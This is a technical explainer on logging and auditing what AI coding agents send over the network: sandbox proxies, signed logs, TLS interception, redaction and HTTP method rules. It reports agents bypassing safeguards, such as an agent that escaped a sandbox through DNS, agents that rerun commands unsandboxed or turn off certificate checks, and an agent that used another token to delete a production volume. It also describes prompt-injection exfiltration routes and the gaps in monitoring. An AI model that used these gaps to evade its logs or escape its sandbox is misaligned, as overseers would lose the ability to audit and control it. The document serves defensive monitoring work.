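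Some records can still go missing, but the system tries to make each loss visible. Ghosh argues that losing a record silently is worse than never promising to keep it, because a reader can't tell "did not happen" from "was not recorded". Records that a reviewer would need, such as uses of a secret, wait in a queue that holds 4,096 records. If the queue can't accept one, the system stops the virtual machine and writes a gap record with the number of losses and the reason. If the record of a result is lost, the system counts it in the gap record but lets the job continue, so the log may show that a connection was allowed but not how it ended. The system also writes at most 20 records of its own refusals per second and only counts the rest.

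In a demonstration, an operator ran seven commands by hand, including two package installations, a request to a host that was not on the list, and a request to an internal address that the proxy always blocks. The run produced 102 signed records, of which 46 were decisions (7 for commands and 39 for connections) and 46 were their results. The other 10 covered the settings, the start and end of the run, two refusals, one approval request that nobody granted, and one use of a secret.

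Evidence that the design works is still limited. All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real machine in October 2026, but they are scripted attempts at each exit. Ghosh has not yet tested the design against a capable agent instructed to escape, and reports no measurements of how much signing slows a job. Automated testing with malformed input found nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a credential to one site while the record named another, so the signed record would have been false even though no one had tampered with it.

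### AgentBouncer: a decision for each request

AgentBouncer makes decisions about requests rather than connections. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like a connection to some address on port 443. Their proxy therefore decrypts HTTPS traffic and splits each request into an operation (the HTTP method), a resource (the URL) and the request body. For (e), this would produce 40 separate requests, each with its own path and new billing status.

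A language model, the arbiter, then judges whether a request is safe and whether the task needs it. It receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason, but not the output of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If it denies a request, the command receives a permission error and the agent gets an explanation. The arbiter also writes a one-sentence justification for each of its decisions, for later auditing. File operations go through the same process. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle nearly everything, so the arbiter made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average run.

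The evaluation used 85 harmful goals, such as sending a file to an outside server or deleting a system file. Joos and Pradel planted each goal in four ways: in the task description, in a tool with a hidden function, in a script on the machine, and in the code repository. AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of the 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were partial steps that did no clear harm alone, such as reading a sensitive file. On tasks without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. The average time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds, and the cost rose by about a third of a US cent.

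AgentBouncer and an earlier monitoring system, AgentSentinel, both ask a language model about network activity, but only AgentBouncer's model sees the URL and request body. AgentSentinel judged the connection to the attacker's server safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. The systems differ in other ways, so the content of the requests may not account for the whole gap, but this is the best available measurement of how much harder it is to recognise a harmful action from the destination alone.

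These numbers are about blocking attacks. The study covers only one agent and doesn't test whether the resulting log is complete. For non-HTTP connections through SOCKS, the arbiter sees only the host and port, as in a CONNECT entry.

### When a missing entry proves that nothing left

Suppose a proxy log has no entry for the code host all afternoon. This proves that a command sent nothing there during that time if the command ran inside the sandbox, the proxy was the sandbox's only way out, the proxy logged allowed connections as well as refused ones, and none of that afternoon's entries have been lost or changed. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary use.

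Much of what an agent does may run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, this includes the built-in tools that fetch web pages and run searches, hooks (commands that the harness runs at fixed points), local MCP servers (helper programs that give the agent more tools), and most commands that the user types directly. Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox also run outside it, and when the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude can ask for permission to rerun it unsandboxed. Docker's command-line tool doesn't work inside the sandbox, so the May documentation suggests excluding it. On native Windows, Claude Code runs all commands unsandboxed. OpenAI lets its staff's Codex agents run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, including one that views pull requests on GitHub. That command only reads data, but a looser rule could allow one that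 writes.

Other gaps come from protocols that the proxy doesn't carry. Tracekit Box handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so a push over SSH would fail there, and a missing entry is good evidence that no such push took place. If only an environment variable enforces the proxy, the same push would succeed without being logged, so the log couldn't be used to rule it out. Name resolution is easy to overlook because nearly every program needs it and many filters don't treat it as traffic. As Ghosh recounts, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through name resolution, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

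Even a complete log of the agent's connections can omit hosts that received its data, because a permitted host may make requests on the caller's behalf. Ghosh gives the example of the public module proxy for the Go programming language, which fetches a module from whatever host the module's path names. The log contains only the Go proxy, even though data from the agent may have travelled further. The same thing happened with the web search that nathanfhh recorded, where Anthropic's servers contacted the other sites. If a host has no entries, that shows at most that the sandbox didn't contact it directly. Forced routing doesn't reveal these indirect requests, and the only remedy Ghosh sees is a shorter list of permitted hosts.

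Finally, the proxy may handle a connection properly and still lose the record. One NVIDIA page says that no connection bypasses OpenShell's logging. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, which covers the machine-readable version of the log, describes collection as best-effort and doesn't guarantee a complete audit history. Both can be true, because the first is about whether traffic passes through the proxy and the second is about what happens to the records afterwards. According to an April 2026 preview of the same documentation, OpenShell keeps only the three most recent daily JSON files, so an investigation that starts a week later would find nothing unless someone had copied them. Codex sends its events in batches and writes out the rest when it shuts down, so a crash could plausibly lose the last few events, which may be the most interesting.

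An investigator can test for gaps in the log by having the agent make a harmless request to a known host at the start and end of each session. If either request is missing from the log, there is a fault, but finding both doesn't prove that everything in between was recorded. Comparing the proxy's log with a connection log from outside the sandbox is a stronger check, because a connection that appears only in the outside log must have bypassed the proxy or lost its entry in the proxy's log. Published research offers little guidance on how often either happens. Of the 39 papers on the security of agents' execution that Rashidi surveys, one is mainly about controlling outbound traffic and one is mainly about records of what an agent did.

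### Who could have changed the log

A log on the agent's own machine is weak evidence if the agent could have edited it. Forced routing stops commands from reaching the network directly, but it doesn't by itself protect the log file. A command that runs outside the sandbox normally has all the permissions of the user who started it, so it may be able to edit the log. Sending each entry to another machine as soon as it's written removes most of this risk. An attacker who later takes over the agent's machine can block or fake new entries but can't change those already sent.

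Signatures make changes detectable. The signer computes a value from the record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is the one that the signer signed. To detect deletions as well, a log can link its records in a hash chain. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value that in practice no other data will produce. Each link then combines the previous value with the next record:

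h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

If someone removes or alters record r_5, h_5 and every later value no longer match. Cutting records off the end would leave a shorter but valid chain, so the log also needs a signed statement of where it ends. Tracekit Box writes a final record when a run closes. Its verifier checks that the record numbers have no gaps and that a signed checkpoint, a summary of the whole log at one moment, includes both the first and the last record.

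All of this assumes that the signing key is safe. Anyone who has it can write a false record, or recompute the entire chain without the entry they want to hide, and the result will pass every check. According to Ghosh, who can get the key depends on how the signer is run. If the signer runs under the same user account as the rest of the system, the agent can't reach the key from inside its virtual machine, but any other program run by that user can. If the signer has its own account, the machine's administrator still can. When the system runs as a job on GitHub's servers, the job could forge the record. All the logs in the paper come from signers in the weakest arrangement, and the verifier labels them as such.

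An outside witness, a separate machine that adds its own signature to each checkpoint, makes it harder to alter past log entries. If the operator later produces a version of the log without the entry for (e), that version will conflict with a checkpoint the witness has already signed. But the witness signs only a summary of the log, so its signature doesn't show whether a record was true when the signer wrote it, or whether the proxy reported every connection to the signer. It also doesn't reveal changes made to a record before the next checkpoint.

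Signatures therefore don't fill the gaps described in the previous part. The verifier for the 102-record demonstration reports that the records are intact and, separately, that it does not cover processes inside the virtual machine. The log is complete for outbound connections because the virtual machine had no other exit, but the signed file alone cannot prove that. It contains a statement that the job ran in such a machine, but at the weakest level of assurance, someone with access to the key could have signed the same statement about a job that ran with an ordinary network connection.

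## What does TLS hide, and how can the content be read?

A proxy that only relays encrypted tunnels can't record which customers command (e) changed. To record that, a program has to read the 40 updates before the client encrypts them, or decrypt them on the way. There are several ways to do this, but each fails for some commands and can fill a log with access tokens and customers' data.

### The handshake as seen from outside

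TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, starts with two messages that anyone on the path can read. The client sends a ClientHello, and the server answers with a ServerHello. Each message contains half of a key exchange. In the classic form, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. The server picks b and sends g^b mod p. Both can then calculate the same value,

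(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab) mod p

and derive their encryption keys from it. An observer who has both messages has no practical way to find a, b or the shared value. TLS 1.3 normally uses an elliptic-curve version of this exchange, increasingly combined with a method designed to resist quantum computers. The secrets are new for each connection, so a company that stores its encrypted traffic can't decrypt it later, even with the server's private key.

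| Message | Sender | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | Client | Server name, supported ciphers and protocols, the client's half of the key exchange |
| ServerHello | Server | Chosen cipher, the server's half of the key exchange |
| Server's settings, certificate and proof that it holds the matching key | Server | Size and timing |
| Confirmation, and the client's certificate if the server asks for one | Client | Size and timing |
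| HTTP requests and responses | Both | Size and timing |

The client sends the server name (SNI) so that a server with several sites at one address can present the right certificate. A client that connects to a bare IP address normally sends no server name. TLS 1.2, the previous version, also sent the server's certificate unencrypted, so monitoring tools could log it. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate along with the method, path, headers, body and status code.

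For (d), the handshake would add the name `code.example.com` to what the connection log shows. The method, project, issue title and access token would stay hidden. A full packet capture could narrow down the unknown outcome a little, because it includes the size and time of each encrypted record. If no packets came back after curl sent the request, no response from the code host reached the machine, but the host may still have created the issue.

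The client also chooses the server name it sends, and it can put a different name in the Host header, inside the encrypted request. A log of server names won't show this trick, known as domain fronting. It works only if one network serves both sites and does not compare the two names, and many large networks now compare them.

### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is an extension to TLS that hides the server name too. The server's operator publishes a public key in DNS. The client uses this key to encrypt an inner ClientHello, which contains the real server name, and wraps the result in an outer ClientHello. An observer sees only the name in the outer ClientHello, which all of the operator's sites share.

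The Internet Engineering Task Force published ECH as a standard, RFC 9849, in 2026. Chrome and Firefox have supported it by default since 2023, and the content delivery network Cloudflare offers it for the sites it serves. Command-line programs are further behind because OpenSSL, the encryption library many of them use, added ECH only in version 4.0 in 2026, and each program still has to turn it on. The server name is therefore probably still readable in most traffic from an agent's shell commands, but it may be hidden in traffic from a browser the agent controls.

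Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) matters most for a transparent proxy or a network monitor, because the handshake is its only direct source for the host name. With ECH, thousands of sites can appear in the log under one shared name. A DNS log could supply the actual names, but clients often use ECH together with encrypted DNS. An explicit proxy still gets the host name from the CONNECT request and only loses the ability to check it against the name in the handshake.

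The proxy can accept this loss or refuse the connection. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, the sandbox with a signed decision for each connection, refuses because its proxy must see the server name to check it. But browsers send a dummy ECH extension to servers whose key they don't have, and an observer can't distinguish it from a real one. A proxy that refuses every handshake with the extension therefore also blocks connections that don't hide the server name, which is probably why Ghosh warns that tools based on Chromium may fail. A proxy that decrypts traffic can instead answer with a certificate for the shared name, and the standard then allows the client to try again without ECH.

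### How a proxy decrypts a connection

A client accepts a server's certificate if the name matches and a certificate authority (CA) that the client trusts has signed it. TLS interception works by adding one more trusted authority. For (e), it would go like this:

1. Before the session, the proxy creates its own CA, which consists of a private key and a certificate. It keeps the key and puts the certificate on the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.
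2. The script sends a CONNECT request for `records.example.net` and starts a TLS handshake.
3. The proxy doesn't forward the handshake. It makes a new certificate for `records.example.net`, signs it with the CA key and completes the handshake itself.
4. The proxy opens a second TLS session to the real server and checks the server's certificate against the usual public authorities.
5. The script sends its first PATCH request. The proxy decrypts it, records it and encrypts it again for the second session. The response comes back the same way.

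The client can no longer check the real server's certificate, so step 4 is essential. A proxy that skipped it would pass the customers' data to an impostor without causing an error in the script.

The CA key also needs protection, because anyone who has it can impersonate any site to a program that trusts the CA. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes creating a separate, short-lived CA for each sandbox, with a key that never leaves the process handling the traffic. Tracekit Box also creates one CA per sandbox and adds a constraint that makes the CA's certificate valid only for the hosts the proxy has to read. Codex's proxy keeps its CA certificate and key in the folder where the agent stores its settings, so other programs running under the same user account may be able to read the key.

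Interception can also change how programs communicate. Tracekit Box's proxy supports only HTTP/1.1 on the connections it decrypts. A client that requires HTTP/2, such as one that uses Google's gRPC protocol, would presumably fail on those connections.

None of these projects reports a measured delay for decryption. Cloudflare calls the added delay extremely minimal because the proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, but gives no figure. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, a guide to interception in Codex, warns that interception slows every decrypted request and advises heavy users to measure the effect. Ghosh has not benchmarked the proxy either, but the automated tests allow a rough estimate. A test in which a sandboxed command sent a request through the decrypting proxy to a server on the same machine took 0.10 seconds, while a test that only ran a command took 0.06 seconds. The difference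 of about 0.04 seconds comes from a single run and includes everything else the request needed. Much of the delay from interception comes from the extra handshake, which (e) would need only once for all 40 requests.

### Why interception fails for some commands

Each language or library on a machine has its own list of trusted authorities, so installing the proxy's CA in the operating system is often not enough.

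| Program | Where it normally looks for authorities | How to add the proxy's CA |
|---|---|---|
| git | A file set when git or its curl library was built | `GIT_SSL_CAINFO` |
| curl | Usually the operating system's file on Linux | `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` |
| Node and npm | A list built into Node | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| Python's requests library | A file in a separate Python package | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
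| Go programs | The operating system's files on Linux, its own verifier on macOS and Windows | `SSL_CERT_FILE` on Linux, the system store elsewhere |
| Java programs | A key store in the Java installation | Import the CA, or name another store when Java starts |

The five commands in the invented session would need four of these settings, assuming the script in (e) uses the requests library. The open-source sandbox documented in devsandbox's *Proxy Mode* sets all five variables in the table automatically, but sets none for Java. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* also lists Java and Electron, a framework for desktop applications, as needing their own configuration.

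Some of these settings, such as `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, add the proxy's CA to the existing list of trusted authorities, while others, such as `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, replace the list with a new file. If the proxy decrypts only some hosts, that file must also contain the public authorities, or a Python script that uses it will reject the real certificates of the other hosts.

The CA variables may also never reach the command. Codex passes only a filtered set of environment variables to sandboxed commands, to avoid leaking credentials. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (2026) gives the example of an `npm install` that fails with certificate errors for this reason. Listing the CA variables explicitly fixes the problem.

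When the proxy's CA is missing from the client's trust store, the client normally breaks off the handshake before sending a request. This failure is safe in itself, but an agent may respond by running the command outside the sandbox, where the proxy records nothing, or by turning off certificate checking, for example with curl's `-k` option. The proxy would still record a request made with `-k`, but if the agent saves the option in a script and someone later runs it without the proxy, the script will connect without verifying the server's identity.

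Certificate pinning is harder to work around. A pinned client accepts only a particular certificate or key, so adding a CA doesn't make it accept the proxy's certificate. devsandbox lists the back ends of mobile apps, some cloud providers' libraries and security-focused applications as examples. For these, the operator can exempt the host from decryption and log only the CONNECT request, or avoid using the program.

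Interception fails with mutual TLS for a different reason. The server also requires a certificate from the client, and the client proves that it owns the certificate by signing a hash of the handshake messages with its private key. An intercepting proxy has separate handshakes with the client and the server, and their messages differ, so the client's signature from the first is invalid in the second. The proxy can complete the handshake with the server only if it has the client's private key.

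Some traffic, such as a git push over SSH, doesn't use TLS. SSH has its own encryption and its own way of identifying servers, so a TLS proxy can't read the push. HTTP/3 uses TLS, but over UDP, which many proxies don't carry. If the sandbox blocks UDP, most clients fall back to an older version of HTTP that the proxy can handle.

### Reading the content without interception

A client can export its session keys. If the environment variable `SSLKEYLOGFILE` is set to a file name, programs that support it write each connection's secrets to that file, and an analyst can later use them to decrypt a full packet capture. Most curl builds support this, recent versions of Python do by default in common cases, and Node has an option for it. Go programs need a code change. The method works with pinning and mutual TLS because it doesn't alter the handshake. But it needs every packet, so a flow log isn't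 enough. Also, nothing forces a program to write its keys, and anyone with both the file and the packets can read everything, including tokens.

Another way to read the content is to hook the encryption library's functions, as AgentSight, the eBPF monitor by Zheng and colleagues, does. Programs that use OpenSSL pass plaintext to `SSL_write` and receive decrypted data from `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches a small program to both functions that copies the data on each call. It needs no CA, and it can identify which process made each call, which a proxy has to infer from ports and times. Zheng and colleagues use it mainly to read the agent's exchanges with its model, which they then match with the processes and files that the kernel part of the monitor observes.

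The average slowdown of 2.9% is for the whole monitor, not only the library hooks. The slowdown ranged from 0.4% when Claude Code compiled a project to 4.9% when it wrote code. The test covered only three tasks, so it shows little more than that the slowdown is acceptable.

The hooks work only where AgentSight can find the functions. Go and Java have their own implementations of TLS, and a program with OpenSSL built into it may lack the function names that the monitor searches for. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, notes that AgentSight works with any agent framework but only on Linux. Ghosh has the more basic objection that code running with full privileges inside the sandbox can stop a monitor there, starve it of resources or feed it false data. This objection is weaker if the monitor runs on the host and the agent can't leave its container, but a monitor on the host can't easily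 see into a virtual machine.

Hooks can also sit one level higher, in the libraries that programs use to make HTTP requests. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, hooks four Python libraries, including requests. It would capture the 40 updates in (e) if its hooks were active in the script's process, but not a request from git or curl. In October 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reported an overhead of roughly 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds per captured call. The lower figure is 3.6% of a call that takes 11.5 milliseconds. A full capture also has a fixed overhead, which averaged 4.56 seconds on a cloud machine. For a short command like (d), the fixed overhead matters much more than the overhead per call.

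Capturing at several levels can distort the record. Retries or redirects can turn one library call into several HTTP attempts, and earlier versions of NovaFabric counted both the call and the attempts. An early hook also delayed streamed responses because it read the whole body to measure its size before passing anything on. In the September evaluation, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or an MCP tool, but its overall completeness was only 0.652 because it did not yet capture some kinds of events.

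If a client lets the user change the service's address, a local gateway can read its requests without hooks or certificates. Wazuh's *Local proxy & autoconfig* describes one for model APIs. The client uses `http://127.0.0.1:7646` as its base address, so its requests reach the gateway unencrypted. The gateway then opens its own TLS connection to the provider. npm can use a gateway too, because its registry address is a setting. The curl command in (d) contains the full address of the code host, so it would bypass the gateway unless something else redirected or blocked it.

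### Which connections to decrypt

Codex's proxy can intercept TLS, but the feature is off by default. OpenAI offers it as a way to control requests. In limited mode, commands may use only the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. The proxy can't check the method inside an encrypted tunnel, so in this mode it blocks HTTPS connections unless it can decrypt them. Administrators can also write rules for particular hosts that match requests by method, path or header and remove or replace headers such as the access token. If a host has rules, the proxy refuses any request that matches none of them.

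Decryption doesn't make Codex's audit events more detailed, since they always leave out paths and queries. According to *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, the rules can't match a request's body, and responses pass through unmodified.

Cloudflare argues more broadly that a proxy has to read a request's content to do anything useful with it beyond allowing or denying it. Its customers can write a short program that handles each request. An example in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* logs the method and full address of every request that isn't a GET, then blocks it. With a small change, the program could forward these requests after logging them, and the log would contain most of the requests that change something.

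NovaFabric takes the opposite position. In the October report, Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that "TLS interception is permanently rejected" and offers a gateway with its own base address as the alternative. The project keeps its detailed design decisions private, but one possible motive is its published principle that recording must never block or break the agent's work. A hook can fail without stopping a request, but a client whose traffic has to pass through an intercepting proxy stops working when the proxy does. Privacy is a less likely motive, because NovaFabric stores the full text of model requests and responses by default. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that this breaks the project's own principle that such capture should be optional.

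By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only the connections where it has to open the request to swap a placeholder for a real token. devsandbox and Cloudflare also need decryption to add credentials at the proxy. Tracekit Box has a setting to decrypt connections to every permitted host, but Ghosh warns that it breaks clients that pin certificates. Under the default, the proxy can't see what an agent sends to the other hosts. A real token can't leak to them, because the sandbox never had it, but source code could.

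Ghosh's selection is probably the best starting point for recording remote effects. Changing a repository, a package or a customer record nearly always requires a credential, so the hosts that need one are largely those where an agent can change something. Gaps in the log are also less serious if only the proxy has the token, because the server will normally reject a request that bypasses the proxy. This argument fails if the agent finds another token, as it did in the Railway case. An operator should therefore also decrypt traffic to any permitted host that accepts changes without a credential, or for which the agent might have its own.

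NovaFabric's position is stronger for recording conversations with models than for recording shell commands. Nearly all model clients let the user set a base address, but a shell command can start any program and contact any address.

### Secrets in the captured content

A request capture of the invented session would contain the company's access tokens for npm, the code host and the customer-records API. It would also contain the pushed source code and each customer's number and billing status. Anyone who copied the log could publish a version of the package until someone revoked the npm token, so such a log needs at least as much protection as the credentials in it.

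devsandbox's example of a log entry has a field for the Authorization header, which contains the token, and fields for both bodies. The bodies are in base64, a way of writing bytes as text that anyone can reverse. The request body in the example decodes to `{"user": "john"}`. OpenAI takes a more cautious approach in exporting Codex's activity. OpenAI advises leaving the text of prompts out unless a policy explicitly permits it, because prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data. The exported events do include a snippet of each tool's output, however, so a secret that a command prints could still end up in the log.

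The simplest redaction drops certain fields, such as the Authorization and Cookie headers, before the proxy writes the entry. This works when clients send secrets only in those fields, but it misses a token in an address or a body. If the proxy has the secret, it can search for the exact value. Tracekit Box searches for it in plain form and in several encodings, including base64 and hexadecimal. Automated testing found ways past its redaction, all since fixed. In one, the marker that replaced a secret could join with the surrounding bytes to form the secret again. In another, the proxy read a response in pieces and left parts of a secret in place.

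The recorder has to use pattern matching to find secrets that the proxy hasn't been given. NovaFabric's scanner removed all 14 types of credential that Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted and left all 9 harmless decoys alone. An earlier measurement had to be withdrawn because of a fault in the test data. The result shows only that the rules work for the formats they cover. The documented gaps include passwords, database connection strings, private keys in the common PEM format, bearer tokens and most personal data. The Authorization header in (e) would most likely contain a bearer token, so pattern matching should only supplement the removal of known fields.

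Redaction can also change the request itself. devsandbox can block a request that contains a secret, replace the secret before forwarding the request, or forward it unchanged and log a warning. Replacing the secret also hides it from the remote server, but the server then receives a different request from the one the command sent. devsandbox guarantees that it removes secrets from the log only for requests it blocks or alters, so the warning option may leave them there.

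A recorder can store a hash of the body instead of the body. If someone later produces a file and says that it is what the agent sent, a matching hash confirms this. Hashing protects short, predictable bodies poorly, though. If a customer's billing status has only five possible values and the body contains nothing else, anyone can hash all five and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this:

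h = HMAC(k, body)

An outsider can't test guesses against the hash without the secret key k. For observations such as the use of a secret, the files that Tracekit Box exports contain a salted hash and the size of the original. An investigator can use a hash to confirm a suspected change but not to discover an unexpected one, and even a single extra space in the body produces a different hash.

Size limits also leave gaps in the record. Wazuh's gateway forwards bodies over 8 MB without inspecting them, but logs that it skipped them. Without that log entry, a reader might take a missing body for an empty one. Even if a body is too big to store, a recorder can hash it as it passes through.

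Storage limits can cause a proxy to delete records an operator needs. devsandbox starts a new log file at 50 MB and keeps at most five. Command (a) downloaded about 39 MB over its twelve connections, and because packages are already compressed, compressing the log would save little space. If the proxy stores full response bodies, five to seven such installs would cause it to delete the record of (e). An operator can avoid this by not storing the bodies of package downloads, which anyone can fetch again, and by setting retention by date.

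Keeping the content longer helps an investigation that starts late, but it also prolongs the risk. One compromise is to keep times, methods and status codes for months, and delete bodies, along with any paths that contain customer numbers, after a few days or weeks. Deletion is harder in a log protected by a hash chain, because removing a record breaks the chain. The recorder can solve this by encrypting each person's data with a separate key before adding it to the log. Destroying that key makes the data unreadable, and the chain still verifies because the encrypted bytes haven't changed. NovaFabric has an experimental version of this, which postpones every erasure while any legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) is active, even one that concerns someone else.

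## What did a curl command or a scripted API call change?

A proxy that can read requests may record several hundred of them in one session, and most only fetch something. To find the few that changed a remote system, an investigator usually starts with each request's HTTP method, because the HTTP standard defines what each method should mean on every server. The response, if it arrived, then shows what the server reported doing.

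### Safe and idempotent methods

The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, defines safe and idempotent methods. A client that uses a safe method neither requests nor expects a change on the server. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once.

| Method | Purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
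|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a record or page | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | Fetch only the headers that a GET would return | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Create or replace the record at this address | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove the record at this address | No | Yes |
| POST | Process the body in whatever way the server defines | No | No |
| PATCH | Change part of a record | No | Depends on the change |

A separate standard, RFC 5789, defines PATCH. As the C++ Alliance explains, a PATCH that sets a field to a given value is idempotent, but one that increases a counter is not.

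Safety and idempotence both describe what the client asks for. A GET is still safe under the standard even if the server logs it or charges an advertiser for a click on an ad. An idempotent request can still do harm, since a single DELETE can remove a record even though repeating it has no further effect. A successful DELETE also doesn't prove that the data was destroyed, because the standard lets the server decide whether to destroy it.

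### Method rules in agent products

A common rule based on these definitions treats every request as a possible change unless its method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS (which asks what a server supports). Codex's limited mode uses this rule to block requests, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the same restriction as an option for Codex tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud. Cloudflare's example program is stricter and blocks everything except GET. Coder's agent firewall lets an administrator list the permitted methods for each address pattern, for example to allow GET but not POST requests to a host. GitHub describes the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent as controlling domains and URLs instead of methods.

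Codex's documentation for version 0.3.1 of the repackaged proxy contradicts itself on encrypted traffic. One passage states that limited mode blocks HTTPS connections the proxy can't decrypt, but the security notes further down state that the method limit doesn't apply to HTTPS at all. An administrator who depends on this mode should send a harmless POST over HTTPS and check that the proxy blocks it.

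In the invented session, the rule would flag requests from all five commands. Commands (b), (c) and (e) changed something, and (d) may have. The rule flags the install in (a) only because npm uses a POST for its audit, which just looks something up. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm like this in a few seconds. It is more serious if the rule wrongly passes a request as harmless, because a reviewer may never look at it.

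### Requests that the rule gets wrong

Some servers change data in response to a GET request. The HTTP standard gives the example of content editing software that uses addresses ending in `page?do=delete`. It requires the site's owner to refuse such actions when they are requested with a safe method like GET, but the client can't tell whether the owner has done so. An agent that follows every link on a page could therefore delete something without sending any request that the rule would flag.

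A GET request can also send data out. OpenAI's page on internet access warns of a planted bug report that asks the agent to run a script, which sends the last commit message to an attacker's server by POST. The method restriction would block that script, but not a version that puts the same text in the URL of a GET request, where the attacker could read it in the server's access log.

Searches often cause the opposite error, where a harmless request is flagged as a possible change. A search with many conditions may be too long for a URL, and URLs are more likely than request bodies to end up in logs, so many APIs accept searches by POST. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (RFC 10008; Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) points out that nobody can recognise such a POST as harmless without knowing the particular server. It adds a method named QUERY, which has a body like a POST but is safe and idempotent.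 A rule that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS will flag QUERY too until someone updates it. InfoQ (2026) expects adoption to take years, so reviewers will keep seeing searches sent by POST.

With GraphQL, a query language for APIs, the method is almost useless. Clients normally send every operation as a POST to one address, and the body determines whether it reads or writes:

```
{"query": "query { issue(id: 88) { title } }"}
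{"query": "mutation { closeIssue(id: 88) { state } }"}
```

The first body reads an issue's title and the second closes the issue, yet both use a field named `query`. Searching the text for the word "mutation" isn't reliable either, because one body can define several operations and name the one to run in a separate field. Some clients send only the hash of an operation stored on the server, so the reader needs the server's list of stored operations to identify it. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so a harmless status check would have had the same method and address as the request that deleted the production volume.

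Remote procedure calls, in which the client names a function for the server to run, raise the same problem. A blog post on Bubbles describes it for JSON-RPC, which puts the function's name in the request body. Every call is a POST, so the machines between client and server treat every call as a change. One JSON-RPC request can also contain several calls. gRPC also uses POST but puts the function's name in the path, so a log that records paths is often enough to tell `GetCustomer` from `DeleteCustomer`.

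A tool that an agent calls directly can come with a declaration of its effects, written by the tool's author, but a shell command has no such declaration. According to OpenAI, Codex can ask for approval when a connector's tool is marked as having side effects, and it always asks when the tool is marked as destructive, even if it is also marked as read-only. These labels can identify a change that the HTTP method doesn't reveal, but only if the author described the tool correctly.

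A WebSocket connection, which carries continuous two-way messaging, starts with a GET request. The server answers with status 101, meaning both sides switch protocols, and the messages that follow are not HTTP requests. A request log may therefore have only one line for a connection over which a program changed a hundred records. Unless the recorder also saves the messages, a 101 response should count as a possible change.

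An upload may go to a different host from the API. Many storage services let an API issue a signed link, a URL whose signature permits one upload before it expires. The client requests the link from the API and then sends the file to the storage host, usually with a PUT. The rule flags the PUT only if the proxy decrypts that connection. A proxy that decrypts only the hosts for which it holds a token would miss it, because the signed link is all the client needs to upload. For the same reason, removing the Authorization header from the log doesn't make the entry safe to share while the link is still valid.

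The method rule is still a good first sort for ordinary web APIs. An operator can improve it by adding known details about the hosts an agent uses often, such as which POST endpoints only run searches, and by using a proper parser for GraphQL bodies.

### What a response establishes

Suppose the code host had answered command (d) in time. A capture might then look like this, with the token removed:

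```
POST /repos/acme/widgets/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: code.example.com
Authorization: [removed]
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Tests fail on Windows"}

HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Date: Tue, 01 Dec 2026 14:41:21 GMT
Location: https://code.example.com/repos/acme/widgets/issues/88
ETag: "26e2f1"
X-Request-Id: 7f3a91c2

{"id": 90417, "number": 88, "state": "open",
 "title": "Tests fail on Windows"}
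```

The example is invented, but Debian distributes PyGithub, a Python library for GitHub's API, with a recording of a real exchange like it. In that recording, from May 2012, the client sent a title in a POST request and received status 201, a version tag and an address ending in `/issues/28`.

The request shows only what the client asked for. The first evidence of an effect is the status line, where 201 means that the server fulfilled the request and created something. The Location header gives the new issue's address, where someone could look it up later. In the body, 88 is the issue's number within the project, while 90417 identifies it across the whole host and would probably stay the same if the project were renamed.

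The ETag identifies one version of the issue. If a later GET returns the same tag, the issue most likely hasn't changed. A different tag is less reliable evidence of a change, because a server must also use different strong tags for compressed and uncompressed copies of the same content. A tag that starts with `W/` is weak, which means two slightly different versions can share it.

X-Request-Id is not part of the HTTP standard, but many services send something similar. The code host's staff can use it to find this exact request in their logs, where a search by time and account might return dozens, but it doesn't prove anything about the issue.

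All of this describes the moment when the server answered. Someone may have closed or deleted issue 88 a minute later.

| Response to a request that could change something | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| 200 OK | The server reported success, but the body may contain an error |
| 201 Created | The server created something, normally identified in the response |
| 202 Accepted | The server accepted the work but hasn't finished it |
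| 204 No Content | The server carried out the request and had nothing to add |
| 401 or 403 | The server refused, so normally nothing changed |
| 500 and most other server errors | Unknown: the server may have done some or all of the work |
| None | Unknown: the request may not even have arrived |

The HTTP standard calls a 202 response "intentionally noncommittal". A server sends it when the work will take longer than a connection should stay open, as with a nightly batch job, and may still reject the request when the job runs. HTTP has no way to send a second status code afterwards, so the response should point to a page where the client can check progress. The capture contains the outcome only if the script checks that page until the job finishes. Scripts that an agent writes quickly probably often exit after the 202, in which case the capture shows only that the server accepted the request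 for processing.

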